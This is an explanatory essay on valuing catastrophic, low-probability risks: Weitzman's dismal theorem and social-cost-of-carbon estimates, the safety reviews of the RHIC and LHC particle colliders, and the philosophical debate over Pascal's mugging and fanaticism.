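Losses can't exceed everything there is to lose, so analysts can cap them. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a loss above x is 1/x for every x above 1, so that one loss in ten exceeds 10 and one in a thousand exceeds 1,000. If losses are capped at M, the average loss is the sum of the chances of exceeding each level up to M. The levels from 0 to 1 contribute 1 and the levels from 1 to M contribute ln M, so the average is 1 + ln M. The table compares this tail with two others.

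| Cap on the loss | Average if the chance is 1/x² | Average if the chance is 1/x | Average if the chance is 1/√x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 62 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 14.8 | 1,999 |
| 1 billion | 2.0 | 21.7 | 63,245 |

All three tails are fat, but the cap hardly matters in the first column. A fat tail therefore produces an infinite expected loss only if the probability falls slowly compared with how fast the harm grows. In the other two columns, the cap determines the answer, and analysts have little evidence for choosing one cap over another.

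Discounting also matters again once there is a cap. Discounted at 7% a year for two centuries, an average loss of 21.7 is worth about 0.00003 today. Anyone who accepts a cap in this example therefore has to return to the argument between Stern and Nordhaus about the discount rate.

Weitzman capped the losses in his own model by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He chose the minimum by analogy with the value of a statistical life. If λ is the value of avoiding death as a multiple of yearly consumption, and η is 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Studies of individuals suggest a λ of about 100, which gives a minimum of about 1%. He thought λ might need to be much larger for the loss of civilisation, and a λ of 1,000 gives a minimum of about 0.1%.

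That choice raises the greatest possible value of an extra unit of consumption from about 10,000 to about a million. With the higher figure, a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the minimum adds as much to the average as a certainty of staying at today's consumption. An analyst who simulates 10,000 random futures has a 99% chance of never seeing such an outcome.

### The objections

Nordhaus (2010, a draft of an article published the following year) accepted the mathematics but argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition unreasonable, because it implies that a society would pay almost anything to remove a vanishingly small chance of ruin. People do not behave like that, since they drive to work and their governments spend only modest sums on watching for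 asteroids. The extreme cases are also hard to take literally. If s is 12, an outcome just one standard deviation below the average leaves people with a few millionths of the consumption they expected.

He also argued that governments would have time to react. When he put extreme assumptions into his own model, the economy collapsed only if climate sensitivity was high, damage rose very steeply and governments failed to cut emissions. Weitzman had acknowledged that governments might react in time, but he replied that the long delay between emissions and warming might leave little room for a late correction, since people might not learn that sensitivity was high until they had committed themselves to much of the warming.

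Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), focused on the value of an extra unit of consumption. If an analyst caps that value, its average is finite however fat the tail is, and a thin-tailed forecast can justify more spending on protection than a fat-tailed one. Suppose an extra pound is worth £1 in an ordinary future and £10 after a severe loss. One forecast gives a 10% chance of a severe loss and no chance of anything worse. A second gives a 2% chance of a severe loss and a 0.5% chance of near-total collapse, in which an extra pound is worth the capped value of £100. The average value of an extra pound is £1.90 under the first forecast and £1.68 under the second, so the thin-tailed forecast justifies more spending.

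If the cap is £1,000, however, the second average rises to £6.18. Weitzman had already made the general point that a cap removes the infinity but leaves a large number, whose size depends on a limit that nobody understands well. Pindyck is right that the infinite loss comes from an implausible assumption about welfare. But his remedy requires analysts to say how bad the worst outcome is, and their answer may decide the policy.

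Another way to avoid an infinite loss is to cap the temperature forecast, since the laws of physics probably set some maximum. Weitzman answered that a limit on temperature would not usefully limit the damage, because economists know so little about what extreme heat would do. In a 2012 paper, he showed how much the choice of damage formula matters. The standard formula, in which damage rises roughly with the square of temperature, implies that 12°C of warming would reduce output by about a quarter. He proposed an alternative that gives nearly the same results for small amounts of warming, but a 50% loss at 6°C and a 99% loss at 12°C. If η is 2, 12°C of warming would multiply the value of an extra pound by 1.8 under the standard formula and by about 10,000 under the alternative, compared with its value without climate damage. Both formulas are extrapolations, but it is hard to believe that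 the economy would keep three-quarters of its output on a planet 12°C hotter.

Critics also pointed out that climate change may not be the only risk with a fat tail. If cutting emissions leaves some chance of ruin, or if spending on it weakens defences against pandemics, then acting and not acting both have an infinite expected loss. Subtracting one infinity from another gives no answer, so a government cannot use the theorem to choose between them. If losses are capped, the options can be compared again. In the 1/x example, a policy that halves the chance of facing any of those losses reduces the expected loss by 4.0 with a cap of 1,000 and by 10.9 with a cap of a billion.

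Weitzman replied that very few risks threaten everything people own at once, and that most affect only a small part of it, which limits the loss. He accepted that some risks besides climate change might threaten everything, including asteroids and engineered diseases, and thought each deserved its own rough estimate. That seems right, but governments cannot simply add the estimates together. Ian Martin and Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that the benefit of preventing one catastrophe depends on which others a society prevents. Even if each project would pass a cost-benefit test alone, carrying out all of them may not be worthwhile.

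Antony Millner assessed the whole exchange in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). He thought the objections about irrelevance and the shape of the tail were valid for the original model, but that extending the model could address them. He found the objection to unlimited losses of welfare much stronger. Yet he showed that some ways of combining individuals' welfare can make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even when it is only finitely bad for each person. The usual formulas in climate economics are also poorly suited to disasters that change how many people exist. Limiting welfare losses is a general remedy for problems of this kind, but it has its own drawbacks.

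Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities. Most of the criticism does not refute those ideas. The infinite loss depends on his assumptions, but an analyst who leaves out the worst few per cent of outcomes is also assuming, usually without evidence, that they do not matter.

### Extreme outcomes in the social cost of carbon

Governments apply climate economics mainly through the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Analysts run a model with and without the extra tonne and discount the difference in damages. They usually repeat this thousands of times with different values for climate sensitivity and economic growth, and average the results.

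The average includes only the outcomes that the model can produce. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, pointed out that some of the models behind the American government's estimates did not consider extreme outcomes. American officials had partly allowed for this by also publishing the 95th percentile of their estimates. In 2021 their average for a tonne emitted in 2020 was $51 at a 3% discount rate, and the 95th percentile was $152. The 95th percentile marks where the worst one-in-twenty outcomes begin, but does not measure how bad they get.

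Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner tried to include some extreme outcomes directly in *Economic Impacts of Tipping Points in the Climate System* (2021). A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse. They combined published research on eight tipping points, including thawing permafrost, melting ice sheets and the death of the Amazon forest. Together the eight raised the social cost of carbon by about 25% in the main estimate, with a 10% chance of more than doubling it. Thawing permafrost and methane from the ocean floor had the largest effects, and Weitzman had wanted to include both of these feedbacks.

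An increase of 25% is far from an infinite loss, largely because the studies the team combined do not include a collapse of civilisation. The team thought its figure was probably too low, since researchers had not yet modelled some tipping points or how one might trigger another. The estimate is therefore good evidence that known tipping points matter, but weak evidence about how much the worst outcomes add.

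In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published new estimates, using updated climate models and discount rates that vary with economic growth.

| Discount rate at the start | Damage from one tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $120 |
| 2.0% | $190 |
| 1.5% | $340 |

Lowering the starting discount rate by one percentage point nearly triples the cost, a much larger change than the 25% from tipping points. The choice of discount rate therefore still affects official estimates more than extreme outcomes do. This does not refute Weitzman, because researchers estimated the damages largely from the effects of much milder warming.

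Phillips-Robins proposed a compromise for American agencies. They would still estimate costs and benefits in money, but would also consider fat tails and give a written justification whenever a result depended on an uncertain, very small chance of a very large loss. He rejected the precautionary principle, under which governments should act strongly against extreme threats even when they cannot know the probability, because he thought it gave too little guidance. He argued that officials have to choose some policy, and that by choosing they act as if they had estimated the probabilities. The written justification would be useful because an agency would have to state and explain its cap.

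Federal practice has since moved the other way. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the interagency group that had produced the government's earlier estimates and withdrew them. He told agencies that in the meantime any valuation of greenhouse gases must follow the 2003 version of Circular A-4, with its discount rates of 3% and 7%. In May 2025 OMB told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it, and then to do only what the law required. In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions.

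An agency that leaves climate damage out of its totals in effect values that damage at zero. On the EPA's 2023 figures, a rule that prevented 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2020 would have had climate benefits of $1.2 billion to $3.4 billion. At the rate of Nordhaus's tax, $35 per ton of carbon or nearly $10 per ton of carbon dioxide, the same cut would still have been worth about $100 million.

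## Particle colliders and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

In 1999 physicists had to judge whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might destroy the Earth through a process that, unlike climate change, nobody had ever observed. RHIC, at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was designed to smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. It started up in 2000.

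### The fear of strangelets

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, traces the alarm to a letter in *Scientific American* from a reader who worried that RHIC might create black holes. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that it would not but that it might produce strangelets, though he thought a disaster "not plausible". The press took up the story anyway, and Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger.

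A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. Some people feared that one might absorb nearby nuclei one after another, growing until the whole planet had become a ball with a radius of about 100 metres.

The four reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, wrote in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that a disaster required four things. Strange matter would have to be stable without the pressure found inside a star, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to reach other matter, a collision would have to be able to make one, and the strangelet would have to carry a negative charge. A positive strangelet would surround itself with electrons and do no harm. They considered each condition unlikely. Collisions at RHIC are extremely hot and strangelets would be cold, so making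 one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. One model predicted a negatively charged strangelet about once in 10^46 collisions, and RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years.

### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

The reviewers also had evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays are nuclei and other particles travelling through space at close to the speed of light, and they have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. By the reviewers' figures, nuclei about as heavy as gold have struck iron on its surface at RHIC's energies about 2 × 10^17 times. Since the Moon is still there, the chance of disaster per collision is unlikely to be much more than 1 in 2 × 10^17. Multiplying this by the 2 × 10^11 collisions in RHIC's lifetime gives a rough upper limit of 1 in a million for the total risk.

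This simple version assumes that a strangelet made on the Moon would survive. But a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, so the strangelet might move fast enough to break up against other nuclei. RHIC's beams meet head-on and might produce one slow enough to survive. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked instead at the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these would drift into the gas that forms stars, and would eventually consume a star in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet is at most about 1 in 10^19 per collision. At 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, RHIC's risk would be below 1 in 500 million a year, or 1 in 50 million over ten years.

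This argument has a gap too. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that strangelets might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. They could then destroy the Earth after a collision at RHIC, but nearly all of those made in space would decay before reaching a star.

### Kent's expected deaths

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but a yearly risk of 1 in 500 million over that period gives a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar mistake. It used the phrase "a comfortable margin of error" for bounds as weak as about 1 in 10,000.

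Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bounds by the number of people at risk:

1/50,000,000 × 6 billion people = 120 expected deaths

The weakest bound in the revised Brookhaven review, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Under the usual assumption that society is averse to risk, a 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. De Rújula, who led the CERN team, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

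Kent said that these figures are upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk may be zero. But with a limit as high as 120 deaths, the supernova evidence could not by itself support its defenders' claim that the risk was negligible. The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving even if the true risk were exactly at the published limit. An analyst who wanted 95% confidence would have to triple that limit.

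Kent based his limit for acceptable risk on British rules for nuclear waste, which allow a yearly chance of about 1 in a million of an accident that might kill five people. Applying the same standard to an accident that might kill six billion people gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year.

He then counted future generations. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives. That lowers the acceptable risk to about 1 in 10^22 a year. Kent applied no discount rate, because he saw no good reason to favor a stranger alive today over one born later, and the British waste rules also protect later generations equally.

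Kent's result depends heavily on his assumption, which he called optimistic, that humanity would otherwise survive for a billion years. His assumptions imply 100 million new lives a year. If other causes had a constant 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the figure Stern used, the expected number of future lives would fall to about 100 billion, a millionth of Kent's total. Discounting future lives at this hazard rate is legitimate, provided that RHIC does not affect those other hazards.

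Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a different standard, that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, perhaps 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

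### Posner's cost-benefit estimate

Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge, tried in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* to subtract the cost of deaths from the benefits of the research, which Kent had not done. He valued each life at $50,000 and doubled the total to allow for future generations. This put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting over RHIC's ten years. He assumed a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million. Johnson changed two of the inputs slightly to see whether the result would hold.

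| | Posner | Johnson's variation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of research over ten years | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of building and running RHIC | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Value per life | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Expected loss from extinction | $0.5 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Net benefit | −$0.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

Johnson left out Posner's doubling for future generations. Including it gives a net benefit of about $0.95 billion, so the sign still changes. Posner admitted plucking the value of the research "out of the air". The Harvard Crimson reported his probability as 1 in 10 million per decade, but his result can be reproduced only if that is the probability per year.

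The value per life is harder to defend than either. Economists usually used about $5 million. Posner used a hundredth of that because he thought people would demand disproportionately little, perhaps nothing, to accept a minuscule risk. Johnson objected that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was beforehand. He is right that Posner's adjustment reintroduces people's difficulty with small probabilities into a calculation meant to correct for it.

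Posner's probability is also 50 times the limit that Dar and colleagues published. If the risk were at their limit, RHIC would pass at Posner's value per life, with an expected loss of $10 million, but fail at $5 million per life, with an expected loss of $1 billion.

The Harvard physicist Gary Feldman told The Harvard Crimson that such analysis is useful only if the risk is not zero. Most physicists thought the risk was zero or negligible, which left the question of how far to trust their reasoning.

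### The formula for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation and everything behind it are sound. The total is

total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its readers think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

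(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) = about 0.000001

The total is one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total. The correction is trivial for an ordinary risk: if the reported figure had been 10%, the same possibility of a flaw would change it by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

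Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody then knew that radioactivity heats rock. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another required metric ones.

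"Probing the Improbable" also gives figures on how often errors occur. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and about 11% of statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. These figures come mostly from medicine and include slips that would not change a conclusion, so they give only a rough idea of how often a physicist's safety argument fails.

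The RHIC case provides closer evidence. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap that the experts had missed. People can only observe that their planet has survived, so Earth's survival doesn't show that such disasters are rare. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, so the experts' conclusion held.

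### Is the risk given a flaw only a guess?

The obvious weakness in the formula is its term for the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea how large this risk is, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. The table keeps the calculated risk at 1 in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths among 6.5 billion people |
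|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

A flaw in a safety argument takes us back to what we would have believed without the argument, and is not itself evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about the cosmic rays. They argued that even if we can infer nothing from the Moon, strangelets are no easier to make, and the theoretical objections to them still stand. That suggests a figure well below 1 in 1,000. But Kent noted that a serious misunderstanding of quarks could undermine the theory and the interpretation of the cosmic-ray evidence at once. Anyone who uses either a very small number or 1 in 1,000 needs to give a reason for it.

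Critics also worry that the formula would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. (This resembles the problem of Pascal's mugging, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.) Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with catastrophe, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one, and the two chances cancel. RHIC was different because physicists had described a mechanism. But this reply does not settle how much weight to give a mechanism that is merely imaginable. An experiment might also lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and Kent accepted that such a benefit could offset part of the risk.

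### The Large Hadron Collider

In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers dismissed the possibility that RHIC would make black holes, because gravity in its collisions would be at least 10^22 times too weak. They called an accelerator that could approach the necessary strength "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, and theorists suggested that it might make a black hole every second if space has extra hidden dimensions.

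CERN's 2003 safety study concluded that these black holes would evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. Nobody had observed this, and in 2004 William Unruh, whose work had supported Hawking's prediction, co-wrote a paper calling evaporation an open question. He later said physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. CERN nevertheless wanted an argument that did not depend on evaporation.

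The physicists Giddings and Mangano (2008) presented a safety argument for particle colliders in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Ord and colleagues describe it as three arguments in sequence, each covering the possibility that the previous one fails.

1. Several different physical theories imply that small black holes decay quickly.
2. If they don't decay, they should keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and the Earth would have stopped them, so its survival shows that they are harmless.
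3. If they are both stable and neutral, then in some versions of the theory they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left. In the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars long ago, yet astronomers can see very old ones.

If each argument had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the arguments share some physics, so a failure in one makes failure in the others more likely. If the second and third each had a 1-in-10 chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 100,000. That is still a hundred times lower than the chance of the first argument failing, and a disaster would also require dangerous black holes to exist.

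Giddings and Mangano published no probability and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a probability below 1 in 10^40 in a talk. When the estimate is that small, almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the safety argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but did not think it sufficient. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They wanted someone to justify a figure that low before CERN went ahead. Johnson was troubled that physicists had twice in under ten years replaced their argument that black holes posed no danger, first the Brookhaven reviewers' and then CERN's own.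 These replacements are a reason to expect further flaws, though the new work did not show that the collider was dangerous in either case.

Both colliders have since run for years without harm. This is weak evidence about who was right, because they would almost certainly have done so even if the risk of disaster had been one in a million. Physicists have continued to use this approach for new machines. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) applied it to a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, again arguing from the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars.

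### Who decided

The laboratories chose their own reviewers. Kent understood that the American government authorised RHIC partly because of the first Brookhaven review. The reviewers withdrew its reassurances about the bounds after he criticised them, but as far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for a new authorisation, and in 2003 its website still linked to the original version. At CERN, the director-general commissioned the 2003 study, and a committee that advises the organisation's governing council endorsed the 2008 safety case. Opponents sued, but by the end of 2009 no court had ruled on whether the LHC was safe. An American court dismissed one case for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN has legal immunity in Switzerland and France.

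Neither laboratory adopted a maximum acceptable probability. In their revised review, Jaffe and colleagues expressly declined to set one or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. They required established physics to exclude the danger beyond any reasonable level of concern. No expected-value calculation seems to have influenced either decision. Posner's book appeared four years after RHIC started, and Kent's criticism led the reviewers to revise their text but did not change Brookhaven's decision.

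Kent wanted governments to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to debate the evidence well in advance. Ord and colleagues suggested assigning one team to assess the risk and another to argue that the danger is real. Both proposals would cost little compared with a collider, but they need people who understand the physics and whose careers do not depend on the laboratory. CERN claimed that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research.

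## Pascal's mugging and tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

In his case against the colliders, Kent multiplied a very small probability by 10^17 future lives. If the stakes can grow without limit, the same multiplication can make almost any improbable claim look urgent, even one a stranger has just made up. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that any chance of eternal life in heaven outweighs every finite reward.

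### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, and even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. However little we trust the stranger, the probability that he is telling the truth is far greater than 1 in 3^^^^3.

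Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and offers to bring back more tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance of a tenfold repayment. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents, Pascal lowers the odds, because he doubts the man has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal puts the chance that he has the powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10^16. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises 10^18 of them, so the expected gain is

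10^18 / 10^16 − 1 = 99 days

Pascal believes that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, and he hands over the wallet. Every quantity in this calculation is finite, unlike the expected loss in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

The argument requires a tiny probability but no magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the minute chance that an everyday act will change humanity's long-term future. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes apply the label to anything with high stakes. Whether the probability of a catastrophe from AI is tiny is a separate question from how high the stakes are.

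### Fanaticism and the devil's tickets

Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. Ranking options by expected value leads to fanaticism if value has no upper limit. A probability ε of a prize worth V has a higher expected value than a sure good worth v whenever V is greater than v/ε. Saving a billion lives for certain therefore has a lower expected value than a 1-in-10^100 chance of saving more than 10^109 lives.

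*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on speculative research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making endless happy lives possible, so it has the higher expected value.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes cause problems for every theory, not just expected value. In their example, someone on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on.

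| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of winning it by only a thousandth, but anyone who accepts every trade will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting this outcome "recklessness", which is nearly the same as fanaticism, and refusing a trade somewhere along the way "timidity". A timid person reaches a point where no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it.

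Her only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It also lets the devil exploit her, because after 10,000 trades she would pay to have her first ticket back, and he could then start again.

Another objection to recklessness is that it commits people to accepting Pascal's original wager. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward beats any sure good, the same chance of an infinite reward must beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that a reckless person would give up any finite good for any chance of an infinite one, however small.

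### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. He distrusts the intuition against it because people handle small probabilities badly. In studies he cites, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is a fair point, but the same distrust should make us less sure that each of the devil's trades is an improvement.

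He then presents critics with a dilemma. A critic might say that a 1-in-a-million chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain, but is better than saving one person for certain if it could save enough lives. Multiplying the lives in both options by 1,000 may then reverse the critic's ranking, although nothing else about the choice has changed. If the critic says instead that no number of lives at those odds is better than saving even one person for certain, then somewhere between 1 in a million and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities where no benefit at the lower one, however large, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

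Wilkinson's last argument builds on work by the philosopher Christian Tarsney about uncertainty over things that nobody can change. Suppose someone would rather save one life for certain than take a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a million. If she cares about the total value in the world, she must also count past events, such as life in the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know little. Suppose her uncertainty about these events follows a fat-tailed curve (a Cauchy distribution), with an even chance that their true value is within 1,000 lives of her middle estimate. The total then has a 50.03% chance of reaching that estimate with the safe option and a 50.05% chance with the gamble. The gamble is also more likely to reach any other total.

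Under the rule of stochastic dominance, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Even many critics of expected value accept this rule, so she should now take the gamble. But if she spent years on archaeology and learned exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, she would again prefer to save one life for certain, whatever she found. She knows this in advance and still has to choose the gamble today, which Wilkinson finds more absurd than fanaticism.

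### Russell's reply

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that fanatics have the same problem. He uses the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The game saves two lives if heads comes up on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite. A fanatic who goes by expected value therefore prefers the game to any number of lives it could save.

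Now suppose she must choose between two games, each with its own coin tosses. For any given sequence of tosses, the second game saves one more life than the first. She should choose the second. But once she learns how many lives it saved, she will wish she had the first game, still unplayed, because any finite number of lives saved is worse than the game. She knows this before she chooses. Russell proves that all fanatical theories that respect stochastic dominance lead to choices of this kind.

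He finds a similar conflict in a principle behind one of Beckstead and Thomas's arguments, that events in a distant galaxy should not affect a choice on Earth. Suppose W is the St Petersburg game. Games X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each possible payoff is one life smaller, so W is better than either. An extra coin toss decides which of X and Y saves just one life, and the other saves one fewer than twice the number W saves.

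| | Heads, W saves 2 | Heads, W saves 4 | Tails, W saves 2 | Tails, W saves 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| W twice | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

If distant events are irrelevant, W both on Earth and in the other galaxy must be better than X on Earth and Y in the other galaxy, because W is better in each place. But the two combinations save the same number of lives in every case. So if only the number of lives matters, distant events cannot always be irrelevant.

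A version limited to options with finitely many outcomes survives, and it still supports fanaticism. Russell asks what could justify this version except the general idea that has just failed, and he leaves open whether fanaticism is true. Any model a government can use has finitely many outcomes, so governments may need only the limited version. Still, accepting fanaticism and rejecting it both have strange implications, so neither side can win by pointing out the other's.

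### Capping value

Suppose a government can buy medicine that will certainly save 1,000 people, or fund a project with a 1-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction. With Kent's figure of 10^17 future lives at stake, the project saves 100 million lives in expectation, far more than the medicine. We can test each way of resisting fanaticism on this choice.

Bounded utility limits how good an outcome can be. For example, N lives might have the value N × M/(N + M), which is close to N when N is small and never exceeds M. If M is 10 billion, the medicine scores about 1,000 and the project about 10, so the medicine wins. If M is 10 trillion, the project scores about 10,000 and wins, so the answer depends on the cap, as it does in the climate dispute.

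With this formula, people whom nobody can help or harm also affect the decision. Suppose M is 10 billion and the formula also counts two trillion people who once lived happily in a distant galaxy. The total is then so close to the cap that saving 1,000 more people adds only 0.025, while the project adds 0.05 in expectation. The government should therefore switch from the medicine to the project.

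Beckstead and Thomas describe a stranger result. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life come very close to the cap on value. One coin toss offers that many years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second offers 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A bounded theory can prefer the first toss, because the extra second of misery counts for more than all the extra happy years. Beckstead and Thomas also find a limit on how bad things can be harder to believe in than a limit on how good they can be, since further years of suffering do not seem to matter less and less.

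Even so, bounded utility is probably the most coherent way to reject fanaticism. If utility is bounded, the St Petersburg game has a finite value, so the paradoxes Russell derives from it do not arise.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. More recently, the philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith have defended versions of this rule. Smith prefers a threshold that varies with the decision, which does not necessarily rule out fanaticism. With a fixed threshold of 1 in a million, the extinction project has an expected value of zero, so the medicine is the better choice.

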